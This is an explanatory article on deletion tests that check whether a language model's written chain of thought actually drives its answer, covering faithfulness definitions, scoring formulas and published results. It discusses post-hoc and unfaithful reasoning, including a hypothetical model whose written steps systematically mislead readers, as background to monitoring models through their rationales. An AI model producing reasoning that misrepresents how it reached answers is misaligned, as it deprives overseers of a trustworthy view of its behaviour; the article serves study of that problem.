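# Deletion tests for language-model rationales: telling computation from answer leakage

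## What is a rationale, and what makes one faithful?

When a large language model answers a question, it often also writes out reasoning that looks like an account of how it reached the answer. A *rationale* is any text that a model gives as the reasons for its answer or the working behind it. People read rationales to check answers and to find out where a model went wrong, and some developers read them to catch misbehaviour. Rationales are not much use for these purposes if they have little to do with how the model produced its answer.

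A *deletion test* is one way of finding out. An experimenter removes part of the rationale, has the model answer again, and looks at whether the answer changes. The procedure is simple, but the result can be hard to interpret. If the answer changes, the model may have lost a calculation that it needed, or it may only have lost a sentence that stated the answer. A small problem is enough to show the difficulty:

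> A shop has 17 boxes of 24 pencils and sends back 38 pencils. How many remain?
>
> Step 1: 17 times 24 is 408.
>
> Step 2: 408 minus 38 is 370.
>
> Step 3: The answer is 370.

Which of these steps a model needs to give the answer 370 depends partly on how it produces text.

### Text, one token at a time

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each round, the model computes one token from all the text so far, including the question, and that token is added to the end of the text for the next round. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) expresses this process as $S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$, where $S_k$ is the text after $k$ rounds, $M$ is the model and $\oplus$ means "append".

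One analogy compares a language model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person loses all memory, and between resets they can read the board and add one word. Anything they need to remember must be on the board, so a sensible person would write down intermediate results. Similarly, the model's internal calculations for one token do not carry over to the next, except where it could recompute them from the text.

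So earlier text can influence a later answer by being part of the input. By the time the model writes step 2, the number 408 is already in its input, and it doesn't have to multiply 17 by 24 again. Written steps help because a single round allows only a limited amount of computation. Most language models are built on a type of network called a transformer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only a narrow class of problems without intermediate steps. With $T$ written steps, it can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size $T$ can solve. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), steps add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but they add real power on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the length.

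These theorems concern what a transformer can do with written steps, but they don't establish whether a particular model uses a particular sentence that way. A capable model may well not need to write down a product as small as 17 times 24. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* that each token can depend on everything to its left, but that on a given task the model may use only some of those connections.

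The text is also not a transcript of the computation. Step 1 gives a product but not how the model obtained it, which could be by splitting 24 into 20 and 4 or by a method unfamiliar to people. Levy and colleagues add that the model need not use words with their ordinary meaning. They imagine a process that adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 when it reads the number back. This process would reach the right result, but a human reader would misunderstand every line.

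### Three things that go by the name of rationale

Researchers have used "rationale" to mean passages from the input, explanations that follow an answer, and reasoning that precedes one, so deleting a rationale means something different in each case.

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) defines a rationale as a selection of words from the input that is short enough to read and sufficient for the model to make nearly the same prediction from those words alone. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) calls these selections highlights and gives the example of a film review labeled "negative". The words "extraordinarily horrendous" are enough to justify the label, but the review contains other evidence for it. The reviewer also refuses to waste any more words on the film, and a reader who saw only that part would still guess the label.

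Some systems pass only the highlight to the component that makes the prediction. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) warns that this does not guarantee that the highlight is the real reason for the prediction. The selector is supposed to pick out evidence and leave the prediction to the next component, but nothing in the structure forces it to.

Often the reason is not in the input. Another of Wiegreffe and Marasović's examples pairs a sentence about a race dog running on a track with one about the same dog running around his yard. The two conflict because people don't usually have a race track in their yard, a fact that appears in neither sentence. A model has to supply such a reason in its own words, and it can do so after answering. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built a system that chose a label and then generated an explanation for it. An explanation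 generated after the label cannot have influenced it, so deleting the explanation does not change the label. Sharan Narang and colleagues, who built a similar system, conceded that it might "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation", in a passage that Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) quote in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*.

A *chain of thought* is a rationale that comes before the answer, so it is in the model's context when the model answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the name in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They preferred it to "explanation" partly because explanations usually come after the answer. They put a few worked problems in the prompt and let the model imitate the format. The arithmetic problems ended with a sentence such as "The answer is 11." Such a sentence is an *answer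 line*, and step 3 of the pencil problem is one. Developers now also train models to write a chain of thought without examples or prompting.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likens chain-of-thought reasoning to thinking out loud, where the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. It adds that if a system does not reason with chains of thought, any chain obtained from it plays no role in the system. The two cases can look identical from the outside, and deletion tests are meant to tell them apart.

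### Faithful and plausible

The standard definitions come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The judge takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning and rules accordingly, whereas an unconvincing explanation would have made the judge suspicious.

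Nobody can therefore grade faithfulness by reading a rationale. If people understood the model well enough to recognise a true account of it, they would not need the account, so their ratings measure plausibility. Checking whether the answer is correct doesn't establish faithfulness either. If a model writes that 17 times 24 is 398, subtracts 38, and answers 360 because of those two lines, its rationale is faithful even though the arithmetic is wrong.

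A rationale can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with any prediction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) equates plausibility with persuasiveness and argues that building systems to pursue it is an ethical issue.

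Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation is strictly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and they would rather ask how faithful it is for a given model, task or input. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that a chain of thought need not describe every internal computation, but say it should identify the factors that causally mattered and correctly describe how they led to the answer. They set four conditions. The steps must be *causally relevant*, so that replacing one with its negation would make a difference. The conclusion must *causally depend* on the stated reasoning rather than on some hidden factor. The account must be *complete* about the critical causes, and the reasoning must be *sound*, although they say soundness is not a strict requirement because a model can reason badly and report it accurately. Deletion tests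 can provide evidence about relevance and dependence, but they provide little about completeness, because removing text cannot reveal a cause that the text never mentioned.

### Two routes from the question to the answer

Relevance and dependence are causal notions. The question can affect the answer by two routes: it can shape the rationale, which then shapes the answer, or it can shape the answer directly, without the rationale having any effect. The direct route is normally open because the question is still in the model's context when it answers. A model might work out 370 internally, write three steps, and then give the answer it would have given without them.

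Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that a chain of thought can come before the answer and still be *post-hoc*, meaning that the model generated it when its conclusion was already fixed. They add that post-hoc reasoning could happen to describe correctly how the model reached its answer, and that reasoning that does drive the answer could still misdescribe the process.

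Bao and colleagues describe four ways the prompt, rationale and answer can be related. In a *causal chain*, the answer depends only on the rationale, not directly on the prompt. In a *common cause* arrangement, the prompt produces both the rationale and the answer, and the rationale doesn't affect the answer. They call this explaining rather than reasoning. In the other two, the answer depends directly on both the prompt and the rationale, or on neither.

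Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, describe how to separate the two routes. If the question is changed but the rationale is kept, any change in the answer must have come by the direct route. To test the other route, the question is kept and the rationale is replaced with one for a different question, so any change must have come through the rationale. In the pencil problem, the replacement could be the working for a shop that sent back 48 pencils, which ends in 360. A model that now answers 360 has followed the rationale. A model that still answers 370 has used the question instead, either by returning to it after reading the rationale or by relying on it throughout.

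*CASE* (2026) defines a rationale as faithful if the prompt influences the answer only through the chain of thought. This is a clear target for training, but it seems too strict for judging individual steps. If the rationale consisted of step 1 alone, the model would take 408 from the rationale and 38 from the question, and would fail the definition even though step 1 contributed to the answer. Part of the disagreement over faithfulness is about scope, since, as *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) observes, some studies assess the whole path from prompt to answer and others assess single steps.

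Under any of these definitions, reading a rationale is not enough to show that it is faithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) distinguishes a rationale that contains enough information to determine the answer from one that the model uses. Only an intervention on the text can establish use, but it does not show which information in the rationale the model used. The model that switched to 360 may have redone the subtraction with the new numbers, or it may have copied the last line.

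### What a single step can do

A step in a rationale can supply an intermediate result that the model still has to work on, reveal the answer so that the model only has to repeat it, or have no effect. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls steps that causally affect the prediction "true-thinking" and steps that barely affect it "decorative". By that definition, a line that states the answer and influences the prediction counts as true thinking, even if the model only copied it.

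A step in a rationale is *necessary* if removing it, and leaving the rest in place, changes the model's answer. It is *sufficient* if the model still gives that answer when the other steps are missing or corrupted. If a model copies its answer from the rationale, the line that states the answer is sufficient almost by definition, so sufficiency alone is poor evidence of computation.

*Answer leakage* occurs when a rationale gives away the answer so directly that the reader needs no reasoning to recover it. This can happen without an explicit answer line. Camburu and colleagues remarked that most explanations in their collection made it easy to tell which label they supported, but they also gave an example that helps explain the label without revealing it. "A woman is a person" explains both why a woman in the park entails a person in the park and why it contradicts the claim that nobody is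 there.

A step's role can also change between when a model writes it and when a model reads it. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, calls these generation time and consumption time. A model may use the steps to calculate the answer as it writes them. If it is later given the finished text and asked for the answer, it may read the answer directly from the line that states it.

Step 1 of the pencil problem is the simplest case. Its result, 408, is not the answer, so a model given only step 1 still has to subtract 38. If the step matters, it matters as an intermediate result, both when the model writes it and when the model reads it. It may not matter, either because the model can multiply without it or because step 2 repeats 408.

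When the model begins to write step 2, 370 is not yet in the text, so the model has to produce it, either from 408 and 38 or directly from the question. Once the step is written, it ends in the answer, and a later reader can check the subtraction or skip it and take the last number.

Step 3 adds no calculation, either when the model writes it or when a reader reads it. The model can copy 370 from the line above, and although step 3 reveals the answer to a reader, step 2 has already done so. If deleting step 3 from the finished text changes the model's answer, the model was relying on that line when it read the text. This doesn't show whether the model subtracted 38 from 408 while writing. To investigate that, an experimenter would have to interrupt the model earlier, say after step 1, and see how it continues.

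## How is a deletion test carried out and scored?

Researchers ran deletion tests before language models wrote chains of thought. They tested models that classified a text or answered questions about one, and they deleted part of the input. Many of the scores now used for chains of thought come from that work, along with some of the confusion about what the scores mean.

### Deleting passages of the input

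DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. Agreement with those marks shows only that a model's highlights are plausible, so they added two scores for faithfulness. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted label $j$ after reading the input $x$. Let $r$ be the rationale, and $x \setminus r$ the input without it. The scores are:

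- comprehensiveness $= m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$
- sufficiency $= m(x)_j - m(r)_j$

In the film review whose rationale is "extraordinarily horrendous", comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence in "negative" drops when those two words are deleted, and sufficiency is how much it drops when only those two words are left.

A high comprehensiveness score implies that the words influenced the prediction. A negative score means the model became more confident without them, which would be odd if they were the reason for its prediction. For sufficiency, lower is better, because a score near zero means the words were enough on their own.

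Some methods score every word's importance instead of selecting a passage. For these, DeYoung and colleagues removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averaged the drops. They also reported the average for a random ranking as a baseline. On film reviews, the random ranking had a comprehensiveness of 0.058, while LIME, which estimates importance by rerunning the model on altered inputs, scored 0.187.

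Chaturvedi, Saha and colleagues (2022) applied deletion to stories in *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering*. One story is about a kitten named Cotton who lives in a barn, and the question is whether she lived alone. The model XLNet correctly answers no. When they delete the sentence about Cotton not being alone, the story should no longer support that answer, but XLNet still gives it. They reason that the deleted information played no causal part in the answer.

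### Moving the test to text the model wrote

An unchanged answer about Cotton is a mistake, because the model no longer has grounds for it. In the pencil problem, however, the question still contains 17, 24 and 38 after an experimenter deletes all three steps, so the model can work out 370 again. Giving the same answer is then reasonable, and it shows only that the model could manage without the written steps.

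Unlike highlighted words, the steps of a written rationale also build on one another. Deleting step 1 from the finished text leaves 408 in step 2, so the experimenter has to decide whether to keep the later steps as they are or have the model write them again.

A basic version of the test, close to the one Lanham and colleagues used, goes like this:

1. The model answers a question with a rationale, and the experimenter records both. Lanham and colleagues collected 100 rationales per question and treated each sentence as a step.
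2. The experimenter edits the rationale, for example by cutting everything after step 1.
3. The edited text goes back into the prompt where the original reasoning stood.
4. The experimenter demands an answer at once. Lanham and colleagues asked for "the single, most likely answer" and wrote the start of the reply themselves, up to the opening bracket of a multiple-choice letter. They then read off the probability of each letter as the next token. An answer obtained this way, with no further reasoning allowed, is a *forced answer*.
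5. The experimenter compares the new answer with the one that followed the full rationale.

The test compares the model's answer after the deletion with its earlier answer, even if the earlier answer was wrong. A model that answers 360 both with and without its rationale counts as unchanged. Some experiments compare accuracy instead, but accuracy can stay roughly the same while many answers change, if about as many become right as become wrong.

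Small choices in text processing can greatly affect the results. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, filter out sentences shorter than 15 characters, which removes "Answer: 370" but not "The answer is 370." For arithmetic problems, their software takes the last number in the reply as the answer, so it would extract 408 from "370 remain out of 408". Their first program for a news-classification task counted passing mentions of a topic as the answer, and with it, removing a step seemed to change the answer of Anthropic's Claude Opus 73% of the time. After they fixed the program, the figure was 3.5%.

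### Choosing what to remove

**Removing the whole rationale** tests whether the model would give the same answer without it. The experimenter must also stop the model from writing a new one, for example by forcing an answer. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) add an instruction not to produce any thinking.

**Truncation**, or cutting off the end of the rationale, shows how much of it the model needs before its answer settles. The pencil problem has four versions, which keep no steps, step 1, steps 1 and 2, or all three steps. If further steps no longer change the answer, Lanham and colleagues treat this as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. Because truncation starts from the end, it removes a final answer line before any of the steps.

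**Removing one step** tests whether the model needs that step when it has all the others. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) describes this as a stricter test than truncation, which tests only whether some opening part of the rationale is enough for the model to reach its answer. The two tests can give different results for the same step. Truncating the pencil rationale before step 2 also removes the answer line, while removing only step 2 leaves the answer line for the model to copy.

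**Keeping only one step** tests whether that step is enough on its own. The test can also keep several steps. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) keeps only a chosen subset, partly because its single-step edits had revealed little.

**Replacing text with filler** helps separate two effects of deletion, since a shorter rationale gives the model fewer rounds of computation as well as less information. Lanham and colleagues replaced the whole rationale with repeated dots, trying lengths from zero up to that of the longest rationale they had collected for the question. Liu and colleagues used real reasoning from an unrelated task, cut to the same number of tokens as the original rationale. For example, a question about a pattern of binary digits might come with a calculation of a calendar date. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need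 the rationale's content, though it may have needed the extra computation.

A corruption test replaces correct content with wrong content. Zhao and colleagues add small random offsets to the numbers, which might turn step 1 into "17 times 24 is 411". A model that then answers 373 has followed the false number, rather than failing because the true one was missing. They measure each step's effect twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps also altered.

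**Removing a step and letting the model continue** tests whether the step affects the model's final answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, give a reason to prefer this to forcing an immediate answer. Suppose a model always writes a crucial sentence late in its reasoning. Every answer forced before that sentence will be poor, so an earlier sentence will seem unimportant even if it had already led the model toward the right answer.

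They therefore use resampling. From a given point, they generate 100 continuations that include the original sentence and 100 that start without it. They then compare the two sets of final answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. If step 1 of the pencil problem is removed, the model may write "17 times 24 is 408" again, and that continuation doesn't show how the model would answer without the step. Bogdan and colleagues discard such cases by requiring the new sentence to differ enough in meaning from the old one.

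The choice of method affects which steps look important. In their experiments, forced answers gave the highest scores to calculations, while resampling gave higher scores to planning and backtracking. Resampling also takes a lot of computation. Their responses averaged 144 sentences, so testing one response could require thousands of continuations, whereas Basu and Chakraborty need 15 short queries for a six-step rationale.

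### Scoring the pencil problem

The probabilities below are invented. They describe an imaginary model that answers 370 after reading its full rationale.

| What the model has in view | Probability of 370 | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question and steps 1, 2 and 3 | 0.98 | 370 |
| Question only | 0.10 | 380 |
| Question and step 1 | 0.49 | 370 |
| Question and step 2 | 0.95 | 370 |
| Question and step 3 | 0.90 | 370 |
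| Question and steps 1 and 2 | 0.96 | 370 |
| Question and steps 1 and 3 | 0.92 | 370 |
| Question and steps 2 and 3 | 0.97 | 370 |
| Steps 1, 2 and 3, no question | 0.93 | 370 |

Removing the whole rationale lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.10, so ERASER's comprehensiveness score is 0.88. Keeping the rationale and removing the question lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.93, so the sufficiency score is 0.05. By these measures, the rationale had a large influence and was nearly enough by itself. Neither score shows which of the three steps was responsible.

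To score truncation tests, Lanham and colleagues plot how often the model gives its original answer against the fraction of the rationale it has seen. The score, called the area over the curve, is the area between this curve and the 100% line. A large area means the model needed much of its rationale to reach its answer. They calculate the area separately for rationales of each length, then average the results, giving more weight to more common lengths. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same kind of area but notes that Lanham and colleagues measure faithfulness for a dataset as a whole.

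The imaginary model gives a different answer with no steps and the original answer with one, two or three, so the curve has heights of 0, 1, 1 and 1 at fractions of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. With straight lines between the points, the area above the curve is 1/6, or about 0.17. If the experimenter plots the probability of 370 instead, the heights become 0.10, 0.49, 0.96 and 0.98, and the area doubles to about 0.34. The difference comes mostly from the version with only step 1, which counts as a perfect match on the first curve.

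**Log-probability drop.** *LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025), a method for training models to depend more on their written steps, uses the score $s_i = \log \frac{p(a \mid q, R)}{p(a \mid q, R_i)}$, where $q$ is the question, $a$ the original answer, $R$ the full rationale and $R_i$ the rationale after an edit at step $i$. The logarithm is natural, so a score of $s$ means the edit made the answer $e^s$ times less likely.

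Their truncation version removes step $i$ and everything after it. For the pencil problem:

- From step 1 onward: $\log(0.98/0.10) = 2.28$
- From step 2 onward: $\log(0.98/0.49) = 0.69$
- Step 3 only: $\log(0.98/0.96) = 0.02$

The middle score means that 370 has become half as likely, since $e^{0.69}$ is about 2. The mean over the three steps is 1.00.

*LIFT*'s main score replaces a step with an irrelevant fact from a similar domain, rather than deleting it, and has the model rewrite the later steps. If "105 plus 106 is 211" replaces step 1 and the probability of 370 is 0.70 after the rewrite, the score is $\log(0.98/0.70) = 0.34$. A "static" version keeps the original steps 2 and 3. If the probability is then 0.96, the score is only 0.02. Swaroop and colleagues point out that changing an early step has little effect on the static score when a later step already contains the calculation of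 the answer. When they selected training examples, they discarded scores above 8 because the text that produced them was typically incoherent.

The log drop depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, so a fall from 0.98 to 0.49 and a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 both score 0.69. ERASER's subtraction would score them 0.49 and 0.01. Liu and colleagues divide the log drop by $-(\log p_{\text{orig}} + \log p_{\text{new}})$, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. Removing the whole pencil rationale scores 0.98 on this scale. But a fall from 0.999 to 0.99 scores 0.82, so a near-certain answer can get a high score for a trivial change. The scale makes more sense for comparisons, and Liu and colleagues use it to measure how far the score moves from its starting value during training.

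*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* uses log-probabilities to score the steps as well as the final answer. It compares each step's probability given everything before it with its probability given only the earlier steps that logically support it. If the pencil rationale stopped at step 2, the answer would follow from that step alone. Adding step 1 raises the probability of 370 from 0.95 to 0.96, a log difference of 0.01. This method counts that 0.01 as dependence that the written logic doesn't account for.

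Basu and Chakraborty's Step-Level Reasoning Capacity (SLRC) depends only on whether the model's answer changes. The formula is $\text{SLRC} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$. Necessity is the share of a rationale's steps whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share that lead to the answer when the model sees each one alone. In their example, two of six steps are necessary and one is sufficient, so SLRC is $0.33 \times 0.83$, or about 0.28.

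For the pencil problem, removing any single step leaves the answer at 370, so necessity is 0. Each step alone also leads to 370, so sufficiency is 1 and SLRC is $0 \times 0 = 0$. Basu and Chakraborty describe a score of zero as "perfectly rigid". Yet this model would have answered 380 without a rationale, and ERASER's comprehensiveness was 0.88, so the steps matter together even though no single one is needed. To catch such cases, Basu and Chakraborty also compare accuracy with and without a rationale. They use "scaffolding" for a model whose accuracy rises by more than 20 percentage points with a rationale while its necessity is 20% or less.

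The model's input still includes the question during their sufficiency test. If a model can answer from the question alone, almost any step will seem sufficient, even one as uninformative as "The shop sells pencils." Evaluators should therefore compare a high sufficiency score with the model's accuracy when it is given only the question.

One drawback of combining scores is that a single low score can pull down the total. If necessity is zero, SLRC is zero whatever the sufficiency. *CASE* takes the fourth root of the product of four scores, which cover filler, truncation and the two routes from question to answer, so one score near zero can also pull down its total.

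### Two opposite meanings of "sufficiency"

The pencil rationale has a sufficiency of 0.05 under ERASER and 1 under SLRC, and both scores indicate that the text suffices. The ERASER score is low when the model loses little by seeing only the rationale, while the SLRC score is high when single steps are often enough.

Researchers also differ on whether sufficiency is desirable. DeYoung and colleagues want a rationale to be sufficient, because it should contain the evidence behind the prediction. Basu and Chakraborty count it against a rationale if single steps are sufficient, because the other steps then seem unnecessary. Jia and colleagues apply the term to a whole chain of thought, which they call sufficient if knowing it reduces uncertainty about the answer, and they also consider sufficiency desirable.

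Even work that cites ERASER may reverse the scale. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) keeps the name "sufficiency" but reports $1 - |\Delta p|$, where $\Delta p$ is the change in probability, so higher is better. The pencil rationale would score 0.95 on this scale. The paper also masks the cited features of a patient's record one by one, because its system cites tens of them and deleting them all would remove most of the input. To interpret a sufficiency score, a reader therefore needs to know its formula, what the experimenter kept, and whether that included the question.

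### When the answer stays but the probability falls

Given only step 1, the imaginary model still answers 370, so a yes-or-no score records no change. But the probability of 370 has fallen from 0.98 to 0.49. Suppose the model gives 0.45 to 380, a likely subtraction error. It has gone from near certainty to giving the two answers almost equal probability, so the deleted steps clearly mattered.

Conversely, when two answers are almost tied, a small change in the model's probabilities can change SLRC a lot. For a rationale made up of only steps 1 and 2, SLRC is 0 because each step leads to 370 by itself. A slightly different model, given only step 1, might assign a probability of 0.46 to 370 and 0.48 to 380. Its answer would then be 380, so step 2 would become necessary and step 1 would no longer be sufficient. Necessity and sufficiency would both be 1/2, and SLRC would rise to 0.25. The log-probability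 drop from removing step 2 would rise only from 0.67 to 0.74.

Yes-or-no scores have the practical advantage of needing only the model's text. This let Basu and Chakraborty test commercial models whose internal probabilities they could not see, for one or two dollars per model and task. Experimenters who can't see the probabilities can still estimate them by asking repeatedly with some randomness in the model's replies. Bogdan and colleagues did this for their forced answers, with 100 requests at each sentence. Given only step 1, the imaginary model would reply 370 about half the time.

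## How much do answers change when reasoning is removed?

Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic published the first broad set of deletion results for chains of thought in 2023. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned to be a helpful assistant, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its rationales averaged about four sentences. The researchers cut off each rationale after every sentence in turn and made the model answer from what remained.

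The results depended heavily on the task. Removing the full rationale changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The table gives the area over the curve for truncation and for a second test, which inserts a mistake into the rationale. Higher scores mean that the answer depended more on the rationale. The first column gives *question-only accuracy*, which is how often the model answers correctly without seeing a rationale.

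| Task | Question-only accuracy | Accuracy with rationale | Truncation score | Mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
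| ARC Challenge (science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

How much answers depend on the rationale is only weakly related to how much the rationale improves accuracy. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet the truncation score was the second highest, so the changes in answers must have mostly cancelled out in their effect on accuracy. On HellaSwag, reasoning made the model less accurate, but its answers depended on the rationale more than they did on four tasks where reasoning helped.

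Question-only accuracy is a better guide to the truncation score. As accuracy rises down the table, the score falls, with only a small irregularity in the middle. This makes sense because a model that gets 96% of ARC Easy right without reasoning has few answers left for a rationale to change. Lanham and colleagues similarly suggest that the model may have relied on its reasoning for AQuA and LogiQA because it could not do those tasks otherwise. A low truncation score can therefore result from easy questions, so it is weak evidence that the model generally ignores what it writes.

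In the mistake test, another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error, and the original model continued from there. In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. When the altered sentence said 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67%. It had clearly used the false number, but its final choice was closer to a guess than a deduction.

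The mistake score is higher than the truncation score on every task. One likely reason is that a model can often supply a missing number but may follow a wrong one. The inserted sentences were plausible mistakes at least 80% of the time, so some edits may not have introduced an error, and the true effect of a mistake could be somewhat larger.

### Is it the words or the extra computation?

When Lanham and colleagues replaced the rationale with repeated dots, accuracy did not rise on any task, however many dots they used, and it fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA. Without meaningful text, this model could not use the extra computation the dots allowed. But it had not learned to work with rows of dots, so the result doesn't rule out that another model could.

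The choice of words might also carry hidden information. In a test of this, a model paraphrased the opening sentences of each rationale without seeing the question, and the original model then finished the reasoning. Accuracy was about the same as with the original wording on almost all tasks. The paraphrase covered only the opening because the last sentences nearly always stated the answer, and paraphrasing them would have preserved it.

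### Larger models and harder problems

Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes. Running every test on every model would have taken a lot of compute, so they measured only how often a model's answer with a full rationale differed from its answer with none. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On six of them, it also changed its answer more often than the smaller models, which gained little or no accuracy from reasoning.

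Lanham and colleagues varied the difficulty of addition problems by using 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, each with two or three digits. Larger models changed their answers less when reasoning was removed, and models of any given size changed theirs less on easier sums. The researchers concluded that someone who needs faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

How much answers change depends on the task. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) tested 25 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on a puzzle. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the model has to track them through a series of swaps, writing down the full arrangement after each one. When Xin made the models answer immediately, every capable model scored at chance (one in 24) on problems with four or more swaps.

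Xin replaced one arrangement in the model's working with a wrong one and let the model continue. The puzzle's exact rules determine which final answer follows from the false step. The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave that answer 16% to 18% of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter models gave it 97% to 100% of the time.

Some of this increase reflects competence, because a model that can't track the boxes will fail to follow any arrangement, true or false. To allow for this, Xin also looked only at problems where the model's own working had been correct up to the edit. The smallest model's rate rose to between 39% and 44%, still far below the largest model's, so dependence increased with size even after this correction.

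The two findings are compatible. On Xin's puzzle, larger models also got better at answering immediately when there were only two swaps, from 9% correct at 0.6 billion parameters to 58% at 14 billion. As models improve, they can solve more problems without written steps, and their answers to those problems can stop depending on the steps. On problems they still can't solve that way, better models make better use of the steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this point, proving that on what it calls maximally serial tasks, a model's accuracy depends entirely on the content of its chain, however the model was trained.

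Answer preferences can also distort deletion tests on small models. A weak model that tends to choose option (A) will often choose it with or without its rationale, so the test will show no dependence on the rationale. Xin reports that Bentham and colleagues (2024) repeated the 2023 tests on three families of models and corrected for such preferences. The small models then looked much less unfaithful, but the corrected score correlated so closely with accuracy that Bentham and colleagues doubted that it measured faithfulness rather than ability.

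Difficulty also matters when the model stays the same and the questions change. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that Google's Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted the steps after it and had the model continue. The corruption led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, 22.3% on MMLU, and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The model's ordinary accuracy on the three was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%.

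Jia and Mu acknowledge that this comparison mixes two kinds of corruption. They changed numbers and operators on GSM8K, but on the other two datasets they used statements such as a confident assertion of the wrong option, so they also ran the missing combinations. Verbal corruptions on GSM8K still led to a wrong answer only 6.5% of the time, while changed numbers on multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard did so 64.5% of the time. Difficulty seems to matter much more than the kind of corruption.

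The exact rates are less certain. A wrong final answer doesn't prove that the model followed the false step, since it could have made its own mistake on a hard problem. Two people reviewed a sample of BIG-Bench Hard cases in which, according to a keyword rule, the model had followed the false step. They judged that the model had ignored it in 40% of them.

### Splitting the question into parts

Developers may also be able to make a model's answers depend more on its reasoning by changing how it reasons. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, had a model break each question into smaller ones. For example, to decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, it would ask when each band formed, answer 1996 and 2004, and compare the dates.

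They tried this in two ways. In the first, the model wrote all the sub-questions and answers in one text. In the second, called *factored decomposition*, it answered each sub-question in a separate prompt without seeing the original question, and the experimenters put the answers into a final prompt. They compared both with an ordinary chain of thought on 1,200 questions from four datasets.

| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one text | Factored decomposition |
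|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation score (0 to 100) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |

Factored decomposition roughly doubled the truncation score and more than tripled the effect of a mistake, but lowered accuracy by about four points. Accuracy was still slightly above the 79.7% the model scored with worked examples but no written reasoning.

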